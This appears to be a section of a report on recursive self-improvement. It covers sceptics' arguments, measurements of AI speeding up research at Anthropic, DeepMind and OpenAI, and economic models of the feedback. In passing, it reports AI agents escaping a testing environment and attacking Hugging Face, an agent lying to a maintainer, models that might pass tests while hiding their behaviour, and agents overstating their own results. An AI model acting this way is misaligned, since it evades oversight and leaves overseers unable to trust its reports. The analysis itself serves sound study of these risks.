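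People who worry about self-improvement can reply that they don't need the third claim. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which the feedback is too weak to run away and compute does not grow. In that model, full automation of AI research still produces 3.5 years of progress in its first year, which would be enough to overwhelm reviewers who are already falling behind. Naam's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within months than to relax about oversight. Naam also concedes that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

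### AI as normal technology

The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think that people can and should stay in control of it and that its effects will take decades to spread. They still consider it a major technology, comparable to electricity.

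They expect this because, after someone invents a method, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to change. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric power, they gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

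An AI system that improved its own design would speed up only invention, not the testing that follows. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July, Narayanan said he took recursive self-improvement seriously but was not losing sleep over it. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which automatically leads to another. A superintelligent system might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials could still take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients. Genewein and colleagues agree that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might be unable, for instance, to cure ageing.

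This argument is convincing about jobs and economic growth, but less so about losing control, because most of the slow steps lie between a developer and its customers. AI that builds its successors works inside the developer, where no one has to persuade hospitals or rewrite laws before using it, and where tens of thousands of agents already work. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but a developer that lets agents work on its own training code has already deployed them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a testing environment before any customer had adopted them.

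Slow adoption does not hold back criminals. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but thought AI's risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They agreed that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They also did not expect a smooth transition by default, and wrote that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They favoured strengthening those targets over restricting models, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

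### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the debate should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans hardly differ biologically from ancestors who could not alter the climate, but they can alter it because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They expect the people to keep up at most real tasks.

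Narayanan and Kapoor argue that growing ability leads to a loss of control only if people let capable systems acquire power. Those who fear superintelligence mostly think nobody could prevent that, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power by having developers give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

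"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements all but ruled out an impact. The paper also argues that organisations would catch a dangerous system early. In its example, a robot that was told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and stole them would never be given more important work.

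Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant trained people with good tools, not people relying on innate ability alone. But AI systems can use tools too, so it matters how much the person adds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If AI research became like chess in this way, the people involved would keep little control over it.

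The argument about early failures assumes that a system behaves the same way when the stakes rise. The paperclip thief does not try to hide what it is doing, but a model that recognises tests might pass all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside a model, as Anthropic did with its probes. Critics doubt that such tools will keep pace with the models. Narayanan and Kapoor do agree with the critics that if a person has to approve every action, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp.

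### What present methods may lack

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for helping to develop modern neural networks, thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of system. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that he has also said they will never lead to superintelligence and that the best of them cannot match a cat. He wants systems that understand and reason about the physical world. If he is right, language models that built better language models would still not reach superintelligence.

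Narayanan's doubt is narrower. He expects self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient before it makes them more creative, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, and nobody has a good test of creativity to train models on. He also suggests that people, unlike today's models, can rework their understanding of a problem while they think about it, sometimes overnight. He calls these ideas hypotheses that still need testing.

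LeCun's comparison with a cat is less relevant to AI research than to housework. Much of AI research consists of writing code and measuring what it does, and a system could excel at that without understanding how a cup falls off a table. Language models can also do much more than talk fluently. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of AI to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view, though it fits Narayanan's, because a computer can check a proof. If present methods do lack something, AI may help to find it. Genewein and colleagues list a change of paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, so even if LeCun is right about language models, the worry would only be premature.

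LeCun has changed his position less than the other sceptics. He has held it since the beginning of the ChatGPT era, according to Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). He tells people not to listen to chief executives because, he says, they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). He has an interest of his own as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta.

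### Machines without a drive

Another objection associated with LeCun is that intelligence does not bring a desire for self-preservation or dominance. A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* says most AI optimists agree. Evolution made people want status and fear death, and nobody has to build those drives into a machine.

Sienicki and Sienicki reply that the danger doesn't depend on such wants. Whatever its task, a system may do better with more resources, more freedom to act and no interruptions. The Claude agent that lied to a software maintainer didn't need ambition to do so, only a job to complete. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this doesn't mean every capable system will seek power, and that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. LeCun's objection therefore works against claims that machines will hate or envy people, but most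 of the critics don't make those claims.

### Harms happening now

Other sceptics argue about priorities, which does not require settling these questions. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. Narayanan and Kapoor list many such harms, including entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

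Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly complain in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on human-level AI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

The point about resources is fair, because a regulator who spends a year on self-improving AI cannot spend that year on surveillance. But Brookings also relied on evidence that AI progress had recently slowed, and progress over the following year did not support that. The concerns also overlap, since concentration of power is on Narayanan and Kapoor's list and is one of the main fears about a company whose AI improves itself.

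Disclosure rules and outside audits would help with both present and future harms. Other measures would reduce one but worsen the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would also make those companies more powerful. Making models freely available would weaken those companies but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. The objection is strongest against safeguards like restricting access, which make a present harm worse in order to prevent a future one.

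### How far the sceptics have moved

Narayanan and Kapoor have publicly revised their position. In their original essay, they said little about recursive self-improvement and expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. In September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved it. They also withdrew their earlier view that a cognitive bias explained why AI adoption feels so fast. New features now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

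That November they issued a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors. The statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), treats alignment as unsolved and calls for preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory, though the term could mean anything from an automated search for better settings to replacing the world's AI researchers.

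In his September note, Narayanan still saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close. He expected people to remain essential for the work between well-defined tasks, and welcomed this bottleneck because it kept them in control. But he wrote that people can lose that control under "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that this closed loop is arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute a developer uses. His policy position is therefore close to that of critics who say AI should not build its successors without human approval, though he disagrees with many of them about what would happen if it did.

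### What would count against them

Several of the sceptics' claims are specific enough to fail.

| Sceptical claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Automating every well-defined research task will not cause a sudden jump | A developer automates nearly all of them and its progress leaps ahead |
| The feedback is too weak to sustain itself | Progress keeps accelerating while compute and staff stay roughly level |
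| People using AI can keep up with AI alone | AI clearly beats trained human teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests |
| AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 | Companies safely leave AI unsupervised in high-stakes work before then |
| Language models cannot lead to superintelligence | A language model, or a successor it designed, outperforms the best experts at open-ended research as well as at checkable problems |
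| Machines have no drive to take control | Agents given ordinary tasks regularly gather access they don't need or resist shutdown |

The present-harms objection is not in the table because it is about priorities, and no single observation could refute it. The objection would weaken as self-improvement came closer.

The claim about feedback is the hardest to test safely, because the clearest proof that self-improvement can sustain itself would be a process that was already doing so. By contrast, forecasting contests put nobody at risk, and researchers can watch for power-seeking in agents that are still weak enough to stop. Narayanan and Naam would both want to know whether self-improvement can sustain itself before such a process began, and Naam says that better data are needed.

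## How much AI research AI can do now

AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. It is much weaker at deciding what is worth trying. Its effect on how soon better models arrive is harder to measure. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not sped up its work significantly, but in November outside assessors estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

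### Eight times as much code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80% a cautious figure because its records miss some of Claude's work and people did not write all of the remaining code by hand.

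According to an Anthropic essay, the company's typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The multiple is approximate because the essay elsewhere uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, used a standard economic formula to estimate how much more research eight times as much code would mean:

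U = Mᵝ

M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code.

Kwa's result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for the rest of the work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers would have written eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely quick, which would have freed most of their coding time for thinking.

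The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, its real output of code has risen about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around two. People with AI also tend to write code they hardly need. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had it redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. After allowing for all this, Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

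Even if researchers do get 2.5 times as much done, research won't go 2.5 times as fast, because testing ideas also takes compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would make research go about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double its pace. This helps explain why Anthropic wrote in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code.

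### How much faster people feel

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to be wary of such answers. In a 2025 trial with experienced open-source programmers, METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic, and the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The slowdown is therefore out of date, but the trial is still relevant because people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had sped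 them up or slowed them down.

METR has since found it hard to repeat the experiment. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the follow-up is likely to understate the benefit, perhaps by a lot. Surveys, on the other hand, may exaggerate it.

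Better survey questions could help. In May, METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools and asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work was. Someone who can build in an hour what used to take a week works much faster, but may have produced little of value if nobody wanted the result. That month METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

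Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts the newer survey too in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It wanted someone outside Anthropic to question staff and managers, and Anthropic's leaders to give their own estimates. A fourfold gain in March would be hard to reconcile with the company's statement a month later that overall progress was well short of doubling, unless compute or something else was holding the research back a great deal.

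### Given a goal, and choosing the next step

Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

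Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up in real training, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparisons between models and with a person are more reliable, and they show that Claude has become better than people at this kind of problem, in which someone has already decided what to improve and a computer can score every attempt.

In another April experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

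The agents proposed every experiment themselves, which the speed test had not required. But people had chosen the problem and devised the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked ordinary weeks. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search for solutions at length, but weaker evidence that those solutions will be useful in a real model.

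Anthropic tested research judgment more directly, using records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

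Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers had made mistakes, so they were unusually easy to beat. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently did not favour Claude's ideas regardless of merit. But this result also means that the 64% figure cannot show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. If both figures are right, researchers would have to go wrong more than two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to make the better choice more than half the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more meaningful than either figure alone.

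### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these tests measures whether better models are arriving sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this so far by anyone outside an AI developer.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the scores came from unreleased Anthropic models, which METR did not try itself. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

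METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and on what it assumes about the spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

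When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Including the newer, unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with these models included, a sceptic can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. The public models alone would still allow that explanation.

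Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is an informed judgment based partly on evidence they could not publish, and the benchmark data support it but do not establish it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

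METR was confident that the speedup in Anthropic's progress did not come from faster growth in training compute, but the actual causes were less clear. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup to credit to AI.

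METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) calls the central finding significant despite its limits, and notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

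If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through algorithmic progress, which gets more out of the same compute. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so algorithmic progress must account for the whole acceleration. To double the overall pace, it would need to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since METR may have overestimated the speed-up or AI's share of it.
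2. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up of the researchers has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster, so sustaining the pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess for today is about 10 times.

Ten times as fast here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is more than a team of ten could usually do. Cotra notes that the figure is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But according to Brinsa, they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The 2025 trial is another reason not to treat it as confirmation.

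The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the first two steps require researchers to be only about three times as fast. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the code, which used data from several months earlier. Kwa and Cotra make similar assumptions about how much researchers' work matters relative to compute, so their estimates differ mostly because they start with different evidence.

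### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

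The assessment had smaller problems too. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its access to companies in future.

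Even so, it mattered that METR, which is outside the company, saw the data. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, though it thought a lower one more likely. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as finding that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference is important because Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold at a factor of two.

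METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Most of the speed-up METR described came from people doing more research with AI's help.

### The contrast with Google DeepMind

AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October the company reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

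This is the clearest evidence that having AI write the code does not by itself make better models arrive much sooner. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, because the two companies may use AI differently, and they measured progress with different indexes. If one developer has sped up and another has not, a combined estimate for all developers could well fall in between, as METR's did.

But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the few weeks since October's report, or he may have been using the term loosely for AI that helps people with their research. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it makes that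 report a less reliable guide to DeepMind's position now.

### Ordinary work at OpenAI

OpenAI published new measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), a difference that a single overall figure would hide.

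The agents also do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' benchmark scores to estimate how long a task they should be able to complete 80% of the time, then compared the estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks agents could manage at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

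Part of the gap may come from extrapolating benchmarks beyond the tasks they contain, and part from how employees hand over their work. Colleagues often leave details of the goal out of a request, while a benchmark task has to state everything needed to score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that experts disagree about what the gap means. But an AI system would have to handle incomplete requests, or work without any request, to replace researchers, so Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark task lengths as the length of research projects AI can handle.

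### Original research

METR tried to measure some of this less tidy work in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks to METR's tests, and some with no single right answer. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

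AI models are getting better at designing tests, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably be competent without being one METR would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, since people have to judge each result and may disagree.

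Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed but the models had not seen. A model that has read about a method can reproduce it without being able to invent one. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

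Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent new methods. The test involved only one method, and another might have suited the models better. Even so, 15% and 2% are far short of what a developer would need to hand over the search for new ideas to AI.

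In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) kept the answers out of reach another way, by giving agents two research questions from work that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. The failure is informative mainly because the agents could build and run everything the research needed and still not produce research that experts accepted.

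These tests had similar results to Anthropic's comparison of next steps, although different organisations designed them and used different models. AI does much worse when it has to decide what would count as progress than when someone has already decided that. The exaggerated write-ups are another problem, because a developer that let agents report on their own experiments could pursue poor ideas for some time before finding out.

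### Which steps still need people

People are still involved in every step of making a model, though in some steps they now mainly set the task and check the result. The evidence covers some steps better than others. For example, none of the studies above separately measures how well AI prepares training data or trains a model's behaviour, although models already supply some of the data and scores for this work.

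| Step | What AI can do now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to change | Suggest next steps, sometimes better ones than a researcher who has gone wrong | Choosing problems, finding new methods and deciding which results to trust |
| Writing code | Write most of it at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Setting goals, reviewing changes and doing much of the hardest work |
| Running small experiments | Carry out and improve well-specified experiments, often faster than people | Deciding which experiments are worth their compute |
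| The main training run | Do most routine checks and trace some faults | The most important parts, where METR found no major contribution by AI alone |
| Testing the new model | Design tests of borderline quality | Designing tests that experts would use and judging what the results mean |
| Approving the next stage | Supply evidence | The decision itself |

The last row, unlike the others, reflects who has authority rather than what AI is able to do. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, but a company could give that decision to an AI system at any time, however bad the system was at making it. In the other rows, people are still involved because AI cannot yet do the work well enough. Measurements from the past year suggest that AI is improving fastest on work where a computer can check the answer.

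## Whether each generation would speed up the next

METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. To become an intelligence explosion, the acceleration would have to sustain itself without more people or chips. This would require AI to add research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. A rough estimate from September 2026 puts this feedback at a little over half the strength required, and probably rising.

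### Doublings that shrink or stretch

Most recent studies of the question start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

∝ means "is proportional to", and λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.4, they make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then every time the software doubles in quality, the same researchers improve it about 29% more slowly.

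When people do all the research, L grows only if companies hire more researchers. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more of them. AI is different because it can do the research that improves it. As Ord explains, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

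Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.4, the multiplier is 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. If λ is 1, the multiplier is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, and each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Months it takes if λ = 0.4 | Months it takes if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 12.9 | 8.5 |
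| 3rd | 13.8 | 6 |
| 5th | 15.8 | 3 |
| 10th | 22.4 | 0.5 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about 14 years in the first case and a little over three years in the second. In the second case, the last five doublings take only six months in total. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, which requires λ to be larger than β.

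Ord points out that this version of the model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, because it leaves out any gain from making each one more intelligent. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound.

### What past progress suggests

Researchers can roughly estimate the ratio λ/β from past progress, although they cannot observe λ or β directly. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in doublings per year. If the ratio is above 1 and AI supplied all the research effort, each doubling of software quality would take less time than the last.

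Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected the available estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An older estimate, for pre-training alone, is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A recent one, for the whole training process, is that it grows tenfold. Staff numbers at frontier developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The economists assumed that both efficiency and effort triple, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio would be about 2.1 if efficiency grew tenfold, and about 0.8 if it grew 2.5-fold, another published estimate for the largest models, so the evidence is compatible with both columns of the table.

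AI does not yet supply all the research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues also asked how much that effort increases when models get slightly better. They measured models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

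The economists estimate the actual figure at about 9%, by spreading the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported this spring over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and people's work is only part of research effort, so the average may well have been below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, since early models were of almost no use to researchers, so it may now be above the average.

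This gap is much smaller than the one Naam found, which would require feedback five to ten times stronger to close. Neither figure is precise enough to be reassuring. In a note on the paper, also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call their calibration "very loose". They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, find none overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

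### The part AI cannot do

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times as fast that share gets done. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a research project ten times as fast as people did. If the project used to take 100 days, the part that AI can't do still takes 20, and the rest now takes 8. The project now takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could go at most 5 times as fast.

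*My picture of the present in AI* applies similar reasoning to real developers and estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, their work is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

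The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes on more of the work, from a 20-fold speed-up at 95% to a 100-fold speed-up at 99%. A developer could therefore see modest gains for years and then a large one when AI learned the last few tasks, such as choosing which problems to study. So the sceptics' evidence that a particular bottleneck exists today matters less than how long that bottleneck will last.

Bottlenecks can also appear inside the software. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, while other parts of training may have much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves what it is good at and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves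 an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, where the low-hanging apples are the easy improvements. Such agents have so far mostly found easy improvements, so a burst of these is little evidence of how many hard ones they will find.

### Whether better ideas can replace experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the rest to experiments. New chip factories take years to build, so a sudden surge in AI software progress would have to rely on roughly the chips that already exist.

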